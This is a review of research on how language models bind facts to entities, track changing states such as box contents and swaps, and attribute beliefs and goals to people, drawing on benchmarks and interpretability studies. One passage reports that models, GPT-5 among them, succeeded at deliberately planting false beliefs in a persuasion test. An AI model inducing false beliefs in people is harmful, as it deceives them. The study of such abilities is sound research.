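In 76% to 94% of their errors, depending on how similar the keys were, these two models gave the number of another key. These are misbindings in ordinary use, and they became more common as the keys grew more alike. A third model, which used both types of layer but encoded position in all of them, also lost accuracy. However, about half of its errors contained none of the four numbers and were mostly meaningless repetition, so a drop in accuracy alone isn't enough to show a binding failure.

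The difference between the first two models fits what Enouen and Galhotra found inside them. In the model with restricted position information, a linear probe was worse at reading an item's place in the list (84%, against 95% in the other model), but could still tell almost perfectly which object belonged to the item. The model seems to have compensated by relying more on names, which helps only when the names are distinct. It was much better than the other model at returning several values for one key, a task that doesn't require choosing between them.

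The same pattern appeared in 22 larger open models. Position was the most influential of the three mechanisms in all 13 models that encode position the same way in every layer. The name or the pointer was the most influential in all nine models that vary the encoding between layers, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. An agent built on a model of this second type might handle a long customer list well until two customers have nearly the same name.

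### The same errors in images

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, offer a second test. Here the entities are objects in a scene, and those of the same kind often differ only in colour or position.

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) used a task from research on human vision. The model looks for a target, such as a green T, among objects that each share one of its features, such as green Ls and red Ts. They first compared the vectors that Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses for single objects. Objects that shared one feature had partly similar vectors, as expected if the model builds each object from reusable codes for colour and shape. The similarities correlated at 0.93 with this pattern, but at only 0.63 with the pattern expected if every combination had its own code.

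Reusable codes let a model represent new combinations, but they also make its representations of a red T and a green T partly overlap. When the task also included objects that had nothing in common with the target, the model attended mainly to the wrong objects that shared a feature with the target. Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained models to list each object's coordinates before answering, which makes them process the objects one at a time. This removed the errors in artificial scenes, though the models still had trouble counting objects in photographs. The improvement supports the idea that the objects had been interfering with each other.

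A model that answers a question about a picture incorrectly may have mixed up the objects or invented the answer. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) separate these errors in *InstaBind-Lite*. Their 524 images show groups of three to six objects of the same kind, with questions such as "What color is the leftmost car?" They count a wrong answer as a misbinding if another car in the group has that colour, and as an invention if none does. The method can misclassify an error, because a model that misreads a colour may happen to name another car's, but it distinguishes mistakes that an ordinary accuracy score lumps together.

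Misbinding accounted for an average of 19.84% of all answers in five open models and 7.55% in two commercial models. When Xu and colleagues cropped the pictures to the object in question, the rate for the oldest model, LLaVA-1.5, fell from 34% to 15%, so the other objects had evidently caused some of the errors. Cropping did not help the two commercial models.

About 81% of the misbindings came from an object next to the right one, but random choice among the wrong objects would give roughly 60 to 65% across the whole benchmark. Most of the groups had only three objects, and in a row of three, a model that picks one of the other two at random lands on a neighbour two times out of three. Some questions also name a neighbour, as in "What color is the car to the right of the red car?", where the answer "red" counts as a neighbour error even if the model only repeated the colour in the question.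 The preference for neighbours is probably real, but smaller than the 81% figure suggests.

Misbinding and invention may also have different causes. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) compared how well models answered questions about colours, positions, counts and parts in 200 images with how often LLaVA-1.5 was wrong about whether an object was present. The correlation was about −0.05, but each image had only a few questions, so a weak link remains possible.

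### How far newer models have reduced these errors

Most of the improvement between models in Xu and colleagues' results comes from better binding. LLaVA-1.5 answered about 46% of questions wrong, and three quarters of its errors were misbindings. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered about 20% wrong, and fewer than a third of its errors were misbindings. All seven models invented answers at similar rates, between 7 and 10%. Gemini was the only one that gave more invented answers than misbound ones, but it still misbound 5.8% of the time on pictures with at most six objects.

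Small models do worse. Chodavarapu tested three recent models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they correctly answered only 40 to 51% of three-option questions about spatial relations. Some of these errors may not be misbindings, since a model can also misjudge where something is.

In text, newer models do well when each fact has its own sentence, and the remaining failures can depend on small changes in wording. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave models sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", and asked what one of them prepares or consumes. Models had to link "food" to Alice as its preparer and to Bob as its consumer, and answer without writing out any reasoning.

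Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and much larger open models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, were regularly wrong. A model that stores only one of the two links at each object and guesses the rest can score up to 75%. Most models were almost perfect when the same facts appeared as four separate sentences. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each link can be stored at a different name.

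Bogdan and Lindsey looked for an explanation in the internal vectors of Qwen3-32B. While the model processes text about one character, its vectors also encode the previous character's traits, in a largely separate set of directions. The model uses this information about the previous character to work out who came after Alice in a list, but changing it did not affect the model's answer when the task was to name the tall character. The model can therefore represent a neighbour's attribute at an entity's tokens without confusing it with the entity's own, and it can also fail to use that attribute when it would help.

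Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models in the test, mostly gave the right answers, and each did better than weaker models from the same company. Bogdan and Lindsey could measure only their answers, so it is unclear whether these models can store two links at one word or avoid the problem in some other way.

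## Can models keep track when the facts change?

Researchers mostly study binding with passages in which the facts don't change. If Bob lives in Thailand in the first sentence, he still lives there when the question comes. An agent's context is rarely so static, because backups finish, customers move house, and administrators withdraw permissions. The agent then needs *entity tracking*, which means keeping track of entities' correct attributes as a text describes changes to them.

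### The boxes benchmark

Much of the research on this ability uses a test from Kim and Schuster's *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023). Each item describes the contents of seven boxes, then up to 12 changes, and ends with an unfinished sentence about one box. Suppose that Box 0 holds an apple, Box 1 a peach, Box 2 a clock and a jar, and Boxes 3 to 6 a television, a brain, a book and a pin. Then three things happen:

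1. Put the watch into Box 1. (It now holds the peach and the watch.)
2. Remove the jar from Box 2. (Only the clock is left.)
3. Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. (Box 0 is empty, and Box 1 holds the peach, the watch and the apple.)

If the prompt ends with "Box 1 contains", the model must name all three objects and no others, in any order.

Nothing has happened to Boxes 3 to 6, so a model that ignored every change and copied the opening description would still be right about four of the seven boxes, or 57%. Kim and Schuster found that cases like these had inflated an earlier result. In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues had trained a probe to read the contents of seven beakers from a model's activations as a text described pouring and draining. The probe was right about three quarters of the time. But in 87.6% of cases the beaker either had not changed or was empty at the end, and a single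 instruction to drain a beaker is often enough to infer that it is empty. The probe scored 86.8% on those cases and 3.1% on the rest.

Kim and Schuster therefore left out any instruction that simply empties a box and reported accuracy separately for each number of changes to the box in question.

### Early scores and the role of code

In the first tests, GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. Of the four models in the main comparison, only text-davinci-003, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, consistently beat a baseline that guessed among plausible objects. After seven changes to a box, it still gave the full contents correctly more than a quarter of the time. All the GPT-3.5 models, which had been trained on far more code, did better than the GPT-3 models. Kim and Schuster suggested that code teaches tracking because understanding a program requires following the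 values of its variables.

OpenAI had published too little about its models to show whether training on code improves entity tracking, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compared open models with versions that had received extra training on code. The extra training clearly helped the DeepSeek model and the larger Llama 2 models, but made little difference to Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama, was right on 64.9% of the boxes whose contents had changed. Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent gain, although some of the mathematics datasets were much smaller than the code datasets. A single average would be misleading here, because the original Llama 7B scored 28.67% overall but 97.93% on unchanged boxes and 4.34% on changed ones.

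Small models without special code training look much better on stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) asked models and people where one object ended up in short stories whose characters carry up to four objects between up to four places. A model with only 410 million parameters reached human-level accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost always right, however many objects there were. People had 40 seconds to read each story. When they had to write the answer, their accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the hardest.

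The small model's result comes from an easier test. The model only had to give the right place a higher probability than a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Models of this family did no better than chance when they had to produce the answer. Each object is also in only one place, whereas a box can hold several objects and the boxes benchmark gives no credit for a partial list. Small models evidently learn some tracking from ordinary training, but this falls far short of being able to list a box's contents after several changes.

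### Models assemble the answer when asked

A model could do the boxes task by keeping a running list of what is in each box and updating it after every sentence. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang and colleagues looked for such a list inside CodeLlama-13B and Llama 3.1 70B and did not find one.

Linear probes were trained on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, the "the" in "Box 1 contains the". One set was trained to predict which box each object was in. For objects that the text had mentioned, these probes stayed below 0.3 accuracy in CodeLlama, where guessing would give about 0.12. A second set was trained to predict only whether each object was in the queried box, and reached almost 0.9.

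The second figure overstates how well the probes did, because most of the objects in a passage are not in the box in question and a probe can often be right by answering "no". By a stricter count, the probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they picked out were there. When the researchers looked for a box's current contents earlier, at the box numbers in the sentences about changes, these figures were only 29% and 13%. The model seems to combine the information about a box once the prompt has named it.

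The model might still work through the changes in order at that point, with early layers handling the first change and later layers the next. If so, probes for the box's earlier contents should work best in earlier layers. They worked best in about the same layers as probes for the final contents, which suggests that the model combines all the relevant changes at once. It seems to keep no running list of what each box holds, and to collect the changes to a box only when a question is asked about it. Linear probes could have missed a list stored in a more complicated form, but the mistakes these models make also fit this explanation.

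### A removal that applies everywhere

Storing bindings and looking them up later works well for additions. Given "put the watch into Box 1", the models bind the watch to the box much as they bind the objects in the opening description. Removals are harder because the model has to leave out the removed object.

Tang and colleagues found that the models attach a *removal tag* to an object that is taken out of a box. The tag makes the model less likely to name that object later, whichever box the question is about. After "remove the jar from Box 2", the jar fell relative to the other objects in the model's ranking of possible answers, even when the prompt asked about a different box. Erasing the tag at the word "jar" made the model name the jar again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. Probes could detect at the box number that the jar had left Box 2, but the model did not seem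 to use this information. In effect, the tag doesn't record which box the jar left. A move works like a removal followed by an addition.

This shortcut never causes errors in the original benchmark, where no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three situations and wrote 300 items for each. The percentages show how often the model wrongly left out the object.

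| What the text describes | Question | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Someone removes "the hat" from Box 0, which has no hat. | Box 3 | hat | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0, and a jar and a pill in Box 3. Someone removes the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 | jar and pill | 56% | 27% |
| The apple is in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1. Someone removes the peach, then puts it in Box 0. | Box 0 | apple and peach | 62% | 1% |

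The errors with the pill are misbindings, because the model applies the removal of the pill in Box 0 to the pill in Box 3. The errors with the hat are harder to interpret, since the instruction makes no sense as written and a human reader might suspect that the box number is wrong. With the peach, the model also has to account for the addition coming after the removal, which the larger model almost always did.

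Erasing the tag restored the missing pill in nearly three quarters of the failures in both models. It restored the missing hat in 66% of the smaller model's failures and 59% of the larger one's. It helped with only 24% of CodeLlama's failures on the peach, presumably because erasing a tag doesn't put two events in the right order.

These rates probably overstate how often the error would occur in practice, because the models had only the bare text to complete, with no instructions or examples. On ordinary items with one change to the box, Llama 3.1 70B gave the full contents correctly 29% of the time under these conditions and 91% of the time after seeing two worked examples. Even with examples, removing an object from one box still counted against that object in other boxes in most of the models that Tang and colleagues checked. The two models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, and newer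 ones may have learned a better method.

### Swaps

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found that when two boxes exchange their contents, models also work out the result only when they reach the question. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. R and S then swap contents, and the model must say what is in R.

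A model could rewrite both bindings as soon as it reads about the swap, or leave them alone and redirect the search later. Give the three pairs the binding IDs 0, 1 and 2. A swap of pairs i and j defines a function ρ with ρ(i) = j, ρ(j) = i and ρ(k) = k for any other pair. When asked about Box R, a model that redirects the search starts from 0, applies ρ to get 1, and fetches the object originally bound to ID 1, the sock.

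Activation patching in Gemma 2 9B supported the second account. Information about the sock travelled directly from its first mention to the answer, without passing through an updated version of Box R. Information about the boxes went through the swap sentence and the question.

Oh and Demberg then narrowed the mechanism down to 38 of the model's 672 attention heads. When they replaced the output of all the other heads with averages, the model chose the right object with 0.89 accuracy, compared with 1.00 for the full model. Random sets of 38 heads gave 0.34, about the same as guessing among three objects. Some of the 38 heads act as a pointer to the answer's place in the prompt. The researchers took these heads' attention from a second prompt, where the answer was in a different place, and copied it into the run on the first prompt. This strongly raised the score of the object in that place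 in the first prompt, but hardly affected the score of the second prompt's answer.

They found similar small circuits in three other models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, although the details differed between the Gemma and Llama families. Most of the experiments involved a single swap of one-word objects, so they don't show how well a model would handle a long series of swaps.

A long series of swaps is much harder to follow because the order matters. If the text swaps R with S and then S with T, Box R ends up with the sock. If the same swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up with the toy. A model looking for the latest of several addresses for Bob can ignore the earlier ones, but a model following swaps can't safely skip any that might affect the box.

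### Why writing out the steps helps

A model computes each token with a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take before answering. Writing the steps out gets around this limit. After the first swap, a model can write that R has the sock, S the rabbit and T the toy. These words become part of the context and serve as the running list that the model does not keep internally, so it only has to apply the second swap to the line it has just written.

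The removal signal at the box numbers fades as the number of sentences grows, and Tang and colleagues suggest that written steps also help by giving it less distance to cover. This can only be a small part of the explanation, since erasing that signal didn't change the answers in their experiments.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, measured how writing out the steps affects accuracy. In one of their items, Leo, James and Carol start with 15, 18 and 15 points. Carol gives Leo 2, then Leo loses 2 and then 3 more, which leaves him with 12. Across 18 models, accuracy on lists of three to seven such changes was 31.7% when the models had to answer with just a number, and 88.0% when the prompt told them to work step by step. With the step-by-step prompt, 12 of the models got all 60 items right.

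Part of this gap comes from the first condition's strict format, which allowed only 16 tokens. On the longer lists, this limit cut off every response from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-5.2 handled the format well, getting 56 of the 60 short items right without written steps, and it still got only 21 of 140 right on items with 10 to 100 changes. With 50 or more changes, no model got more than 2 out of 20 right.

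Some of these errors must be mistakes in arithmetic. But Hou and colleagues also included items in which none of the changes involved the person in question, so the answer was that person's starting score. Nine of the models gave 95 single-number answers to these items, and 86 were wrong. There was nothing to add up, so the models had probably used somebody else's points.

Models that reason before they answer write such steps without being told to. In *MET-Bench* (2025), where models follow objects through a shell game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning lost less accuracy on long sequences than models without reasoning.

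### How far reasoning takes newer models

Reasoning models have become very good at keeping track of a fact when a new value simply replaces the old one. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models 36 long dialogues in which a detail, such as a meeting room, changed 256 times, and asked for its current value. GPT-4o, which was allowed one sentence of reasoning, got 4 right and gave an outdated value in the other 32. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 36 right.

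An outdated value once belonged to the right entity, so answering with it is not strictly a misbinding. The model may also still have the current value. In dialogues about people's preferences, Qwen2.5-7B often answered with an old preference even though a probe could still read the current one from its activations. The model attended more to the old values, especially in the late layers, so it failed at choosing the new value over the old ones.

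Newer models still often fail to keep track of changes that depend on earlier changes. Guo and colleagues wrote logs in which 2,048 operations pass items such as parcels between 16 slots, and asked what a slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and ran out of space before answering nine others. Both got all 40 right when they received the final contents of the slots instead of the history, so the difficulty was in working out those contents from the history.

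Changes that take effect late may be harder still to track. In some of the logs, an operation did nothing until a later line confirmed it. One such log included a proposal to move a parcel from slot 9 to slot 14, which was confirmed 131 lines later. Opus 4.8 named the wrong parcel for slot 14. It was right in 12 of 17 logs of this kind, and in 16 of 17 when the text stated each effect at the point it happened.

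*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts changes by difficulty, using the mathematics of how operations combine:

- setting a value once (x = 4);
- replacing it with a new value (x = 4, later x = 2);
- changing it by an amount that builds on the old value (x = x + 5);
- swapping the values of two variables.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well on the first two kinds but fell to chance on the other two once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

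The paper also proves that an idealized transformer can handle the first three kinds at any length. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, it cannot handle arbitrary swaps among five or more items. This limit applies to a model that answers in a single pass, so it doesn't rule out success with enough written reasoning. It also doesn't explain why the four models failed at the third kind of change, which a transformer can handle in theory. What a model learns in training evidently matters as well as its design. In the same paper, small transformers trained directly on these problems never fully learned the swaps, while networks that carry a running state from token to token learned them at the lengths seen in training.

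### What this could mean for revoking a permission

Suppose Ana and Ben are both allowed to delete project files, and an administrator writes, "Remove delete access from Ben." If an agent's model handles this sentence as CodeLlama handled the pill, it puts the removal tag on "delete access", where it applies to everyone. The agent would then refuse Ana too. If the administrator later restored Ben's access, the agent might still refuse him, much as CodeLlama left out the peach.

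This hypothesis is untested, and there is a good reason to doubt it. The removal tag makes a model less likely to name an object, but an agent that decides whether to run a command doesn't have to name anyone's permissions. The opposite mistake is also possible and more dangerous. If the model attends more to the older sentence, the agent will act as if Ben still has the access he lost.

The closest evidence suggests that written reasoning would help. Guo and colleagues gave four reasoning models planning tasks in which a withdrawal cancelled one earlier instruction and left the others in force. The models chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases, and the remaining responses were invalid or incomplete rather than wrong choices. Hou and colleagues included some items about adding and removing permissions, and their 18 models got only about 64% of these right without written steps. Neither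 experiment included a case where one person lost a permission that another kept.

A direct test would remove a permission from Ben that Ana also has, then ask about both people. In a control version, Ben would lose a permission that Ana never had. If the removal spreads to Ana, models should wrongly deny her access more often in the test than in the control, and erasing the tag at "delete access" should make them answer again that she has access.

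## Do models keep one person's beliefs and intentions apart from another's?

If Ben thinks that the backup has finished but it is still running, he has a *false belief*, meaning one that differs from what the reader knows to be true. An agent tracking his belief has to link the backup, the state "finished" and Ben, and store the backup's true state separately.

Psychologists use the story of Sally and Anne to test whether children can keep one person's beliefs apart from another's. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble. The story never mentions Sally's belief, so the child must also infer it from what Sally saw.

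Sally will look in the basket. If a model answers "the box", it may have made any of three mistakes:

- It gave Sally the belief that Anne holds.
- It wrongly inferred that Sally saw Anne move the marble.
- It gave the marble's real location instead of the one Sally believes in.

A model that attributes Anne's belief to Sally has made a binding error, while one that misjudges what Sally saw has made a faulty inference. A model that gives the object's real location may have answered a different question. All three mistakes produce the answer "the box" because Anne's belief is true, so the answer alone can't show which mistake the model made.

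### Following a belief through a model

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how models tie a belief to its holder. They wrote a set of short stories called CausalToM ("ToM" stands for *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what others think). In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and in the basic version neither character knows what the other is doing. When asked what Carla believes each container holds, the model should answer "coffee" for the cup and "unknown" for the bottle, because the instructions say that characters only have beliefs about actions they performed or saw.

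The researchers studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with 80 pairs of stories in each test. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which has 80 layers, the question about Carla's cup is answered in four steps:

1. The model gives each item an ordering ID, the tag for order of mention. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, and the containers and drinks get numbers in the same way. The IDs of the characters and containers are at their own words in layers 20 to 34.
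2. It copies the IDs of each character and container to the drink that goes with them. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" holds "second character" and "second container", along with its own ID, "second drink".
3. In the *binding lookback*, the last token of the prompt uses the IDs of Carla and the cup to find the matching pair at "coffee". It retrieves only "second drink", which it then holds from layer 34 to layer 52.
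4. In the *answer lookback*, between layers 52 and 56, it uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and copies it.

To check the last two steps, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story that mentions Carla and her cup first and has new drinks, so that the right answer is "tea". They then patched the residual stream at this story's last token into the run on the original story. Patching after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so the patch contained the word itself. Between layers 34 and 52, the patch made it answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. By the four-step account, the patch at these layers contained "first drink", which in the original story is beer.

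The researchers tested the second step by changing the order of the two sentences about filling the containers. The drinks stayed the same, but their IDs changed. When the researchers swapped the vectors at the drinks accordingly, the model answered with the other drink. The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38.

Another version of the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so Bob should now know about the coffee. The model seems to put a tag, the *visibility ID*, on the sentence that says who can see whom. Later tokens have a copy of the tag and use it to fetch information about the person who was seen. To test this, activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla were patched into one in which he can't. Patching only the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to "coffee" in layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens changed it after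 layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both were patched, as expected if the model matches the two copies of the tag between layers 24 and 31. The fetched information is probably the ordering ID of the person who was seen, but this can't be confirmed using stories with only two characters.

All of these experiments used stories that the model had answered correctly, so they explain how it succeeds but not why it fails. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered correctly about 95% of the time in the basic version and 92% when the story said who could see whom. Nobody traced the errors. Mixing up ordering IDs would plausibly lead the model to name the other character's drink, and a failed visibility lookback would lead it to answer "unknown", but these are guesses.

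Smaller models were less accurate when the story included visibility, which suggests that visibility is the harder part. Accuracy fell from 95% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 72% to 31% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Choosing between the belief and the truth

In these restaurant stories, a character's belief is either true or missing. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied beliefs that contradict the facts. In their main test, they gave Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters a passage stating that Anna believes the cup is blue and that it is actually red. They then asked the models about Anna's belief or about the cup.

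A small part of the activations, the *value slot*, controlled which colour the model gave. Changing it affected answers about the belief and about reality almost equally, so the slot doesn't separate the two. A linear probe could tell perfectly whether a colour word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, but this part of the model didn't use that information to choose the colour.

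The choice between the real colour and the believed one happens at the end of the question, in a part of the activations that Steele and colleagues call a *router*. When they copied in the router from a passage about a belief involving a different object and colour, a model that had been about to name the cup's real colour instead named the colour Anna believed it to be. This happened in every case, and the colour from the other passage never appeared. When they removed the belief router from OLMo-2, its accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero, and its answers shifted towards the truth. Damaging this step can therefore make a model give the truth in place of the belief. The models also leaned towards reality when the question didn't specify which was wanted, completing "The cup is" with the true colour 75 to 100% of the time.

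A model may have no special machinery for beliefs at this point. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares three tasks in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In one, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. In another, someone photographs the truck before it moves. The third uses Python code, where "b = a.copy()" gives b its own copy of a list, which stays the same when a changes, while "b = a" makes b another name for the same list, so b changes too.

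In all three tasks, largely the same attention heads, most of them in layers 29 to 35, signalled that a stored version was out of date. Other heads, mainly in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. The researchers could also move the signal between tasks. A signal taken from the photograph stories shifted answers about Alice's belief slightly more than one taken from belief stories did, and one taken from code had about three quarters of the effect. Signals transferred less well to the code task, at under 40%. Human brains seem to work differently, since one region responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs.

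A switch between an old version and the current one is enough when only one character is out of date. If Alice and Bob have different outdated beliefs, the model must also retrieve the right person's version. Sahin and colleagues name this case as a target for future work, and the passages about Anna's cup have only one believer too. Of these three studies, only Prakash and colleagues' study shows how a model selects between two people.

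Research on the causes of wrong answers is at an earlier stage. *Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system for interpretability research, proposes that two kinds of belief error in Pythia models occur when competing computations interfere with each other. It identifies separate attention heads for the two abilities involved and finds that the heads develop alongside those abilities during training.

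### Beliefs that the user states outright

People often say what they believe, so the model doesn't have to infer it from what they saw. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Belief in the Machine* with KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The correct answer is 10%, but the model explains that this is a myth.

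The models did much worse when the false belief was the user's own. They correctly answered 54.4% of questions about false first-person beliefs ("I believe that..."), compared with 80.7% when someone else held the false belief.

A later version of the study covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since GPT-4o in May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, barely better than the 38.6% for older models. But for beliefs of a third person, such as "Mary believes that...", the gap shrank from 15.5% in older models to 1.6% in newer ones.

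The newer models can therefore keep a false belief apart from the truth, at least when the belief is Mary's. When the belief is the user's own ("I"), their errors look more like a habit of correcting users than a failure to bind the belief to its holder. A model that explains why the user's belief is a myth must have represented that belief in some form. This habit is still a problem for a doctor or tutor who needs to know what somebody thinks, but better binding might not change it.

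These results all concern one believer at a time, so they don't show how often a model attributes one person's belief to another. The newest models in the 2025 version are now more than a year old, so current models may no longer make some of the errors.

### Working out what someone knows

A model often has to infer a person's belief from what that person could see or was told. In a classic test, a bag is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate", and someone who reads the label should believe that it contains chocolate. In 2023, Tomer Ullman made the bag in the story transparent, and GPT-3.5 still gave answers that fit the label. The person in the story can see the popcorn, so her belief matches the truth, and the model's error can't come from confusing the two.

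Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a follow-up in which Pi and colleagues found that many errors on Ullman's altered stories disappeared when the text spelled out what the altered details imply. For example, once the text says that the person can see through the bag, the model often attributes the right belief to her. So these errors came from failing to infer from "transparent" that she sees the popcorn.

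A model has to make more of these inferences in longer stories. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, who generated stories in which characters come and go, talk to each other and move things. On stories chosen to be difficult for the models, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0%. These scores are therefore lower than the models' ordinary performance, and they don't show which step failed.

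Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, replaced the stories with a game. Two copies of the same model each pick a word from a list without communicating, and they win if they pick the same one. They need a *Schelling point*, an option that each expects the other to choose. In one round, the prompt tells one copy that it is a tailor and the other that it is a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best word depends on who knows what:

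- If both know both jobs, it is "stitches", which suits both of them.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor, it is "scalpel", because the surgeon's job is the only one that both know.
- If neither knows the other's job, it is "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either job.

The prompt states all of this, including what each player knows about the other's knowledge. Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the expected word almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the others did so only about 20 to 30% of the time when one player knew more, and almost never when neither knew the other's job, unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew. Without that advice, even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble when neither player knew the other's job.

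When one player knew more, the failures mostly came from that player. The tailor would pick "fabric" or "stitches", as if the surgeon knew the tailor's job. In the written reasoning, the most common problem was that a player misjudged or didn't consider what the other player knew. When neither player knew the other's job, at least one of them usually chose egocentrically, such as by picking "fabric" because it was a tailor.

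If a player writes that its partner knows the player's job, it has attributed its own knowledge to the partner, which is a misbinding. But a tailor could also pick "fabric" without thinking about the surgeon. The two problems often appeared together, and some players described everyone's knowledge correctly but still chose the wrong word. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled these errors, and its labels were not formally compared with human judgments. There are also no results for people yet, and it isn't obvious that two strangers would settle on "bicycle".

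Strong models can do well when they have to influence what someone else believes. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models can induce beliefs through planning and action. Its results imply success rates of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tasks involving false beliefs. Claude 3.5 Haiku never succeeded. To plant a false belief on purpose, a player has to keep someone else's version of events apart from its own.

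### Whose goal is it?

An agent could also mistake Ben's wish to delete the files for Ana's. There is less evidence on this kind of error than on errors about beliefs, and most of it comes from games in which one player has to guess what the other wants or will do.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, had models negotiate over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer. Each side had a private table of how many points each outcome was worth to it. The models reached agreement in 96% of 160 negotiations, but identified their partner's top priority only 51% of the time (guessing would give 20%). On one issue in each negotiation, the same option was best for both sides, but they failed to agree on that option in 77% of deals.

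The researchers then gave the finished transcripts to a reader that hadn't taken part but had its own table of priorities. The reader correctly named the top priority of the person it was judging 66.6% of the time when its own priorities matched that person's, and 51.6% of the time when they were reversed. The transcript was identical in both cases, so the reader's own priorities had influenced what it thought the other person wanted.

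This looks like a wrong-holder error, because the reader's priorities are in the context and the reader attributes them to somebody else. But the other side's table is hidden, so the reader has to guess, and it may rely on its own priorities only when the transcript doesn't make the other side's clear. The results are consistent with that explanation, since the reader did only about two points worse with reversed priorities than in the baseline, where it was right 53.8% of the time. If it had simply copied its own list, it should have done far worse. A single model answered all of these questions, so others may behave differently.

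Inferring beliefs was also the weak point in a hide-and-seek game. In Xie, Zhao and Wilson's *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a model repeatedly chose between two options. As the seeker, it won by matching its opponent's choice, and as the hider by choosing differently. Some opponents were programs that formed expectations about the model's next move, and the researchers knew these expectations exactly. When told what its opponent expected, GPT-5.4 picked the better option in 96.3% of 54 decisions, compared with 66.7% without this information. In another test, it had to estimate the expectations from the history of the game, and its estimates were less accurate than always answering 50%. GPT-5.4 could use an opponent's belief when told what it was, so binding was probably not what limited its performance.

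Neither game tests whether a model, given two people's stated goals, can tell which goal belongs to whom. Dialogue benchmarks come closer. *DialToM* (2026) scores a model's account of what a speaker believes, wants or intends by comparing it with a human's account. The score covers the content, the evidence behind it and the level of detail, but doesn't separately measure whether the model chose the right speaker. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) treats the task as deciding whether a text supports a statement about someone's intention. That format could test binding by pairing "Ben wants the files gone" with "Ana wants the files gone" and checking whether the model accepts only the right one.

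### Which tests can tell the errors apart?

The tests differ a lot in how well they isolate a particular error. A test can do this only if other errors would lead to different answers or its design rules them out.

| Test | Error it can isolate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sally and Anne | None | All three errors lead to "the box". |
| Transparent bag | Wrong inference about what someone saw | Her belief is true, and spelling out what she sees often corrects the answer. |
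| Anna's cup | Truth in place of the belief | The passage states the belief, and there is only one believer. |
| KaBLE, "I believe that..." | Truth in place of the belief | The user states the belief, though the model may just be correcting it. |
| Schelling game | Wrong holder, in part | The prompt states who knows what, but the chosen word doesn't show why a player chose it. |

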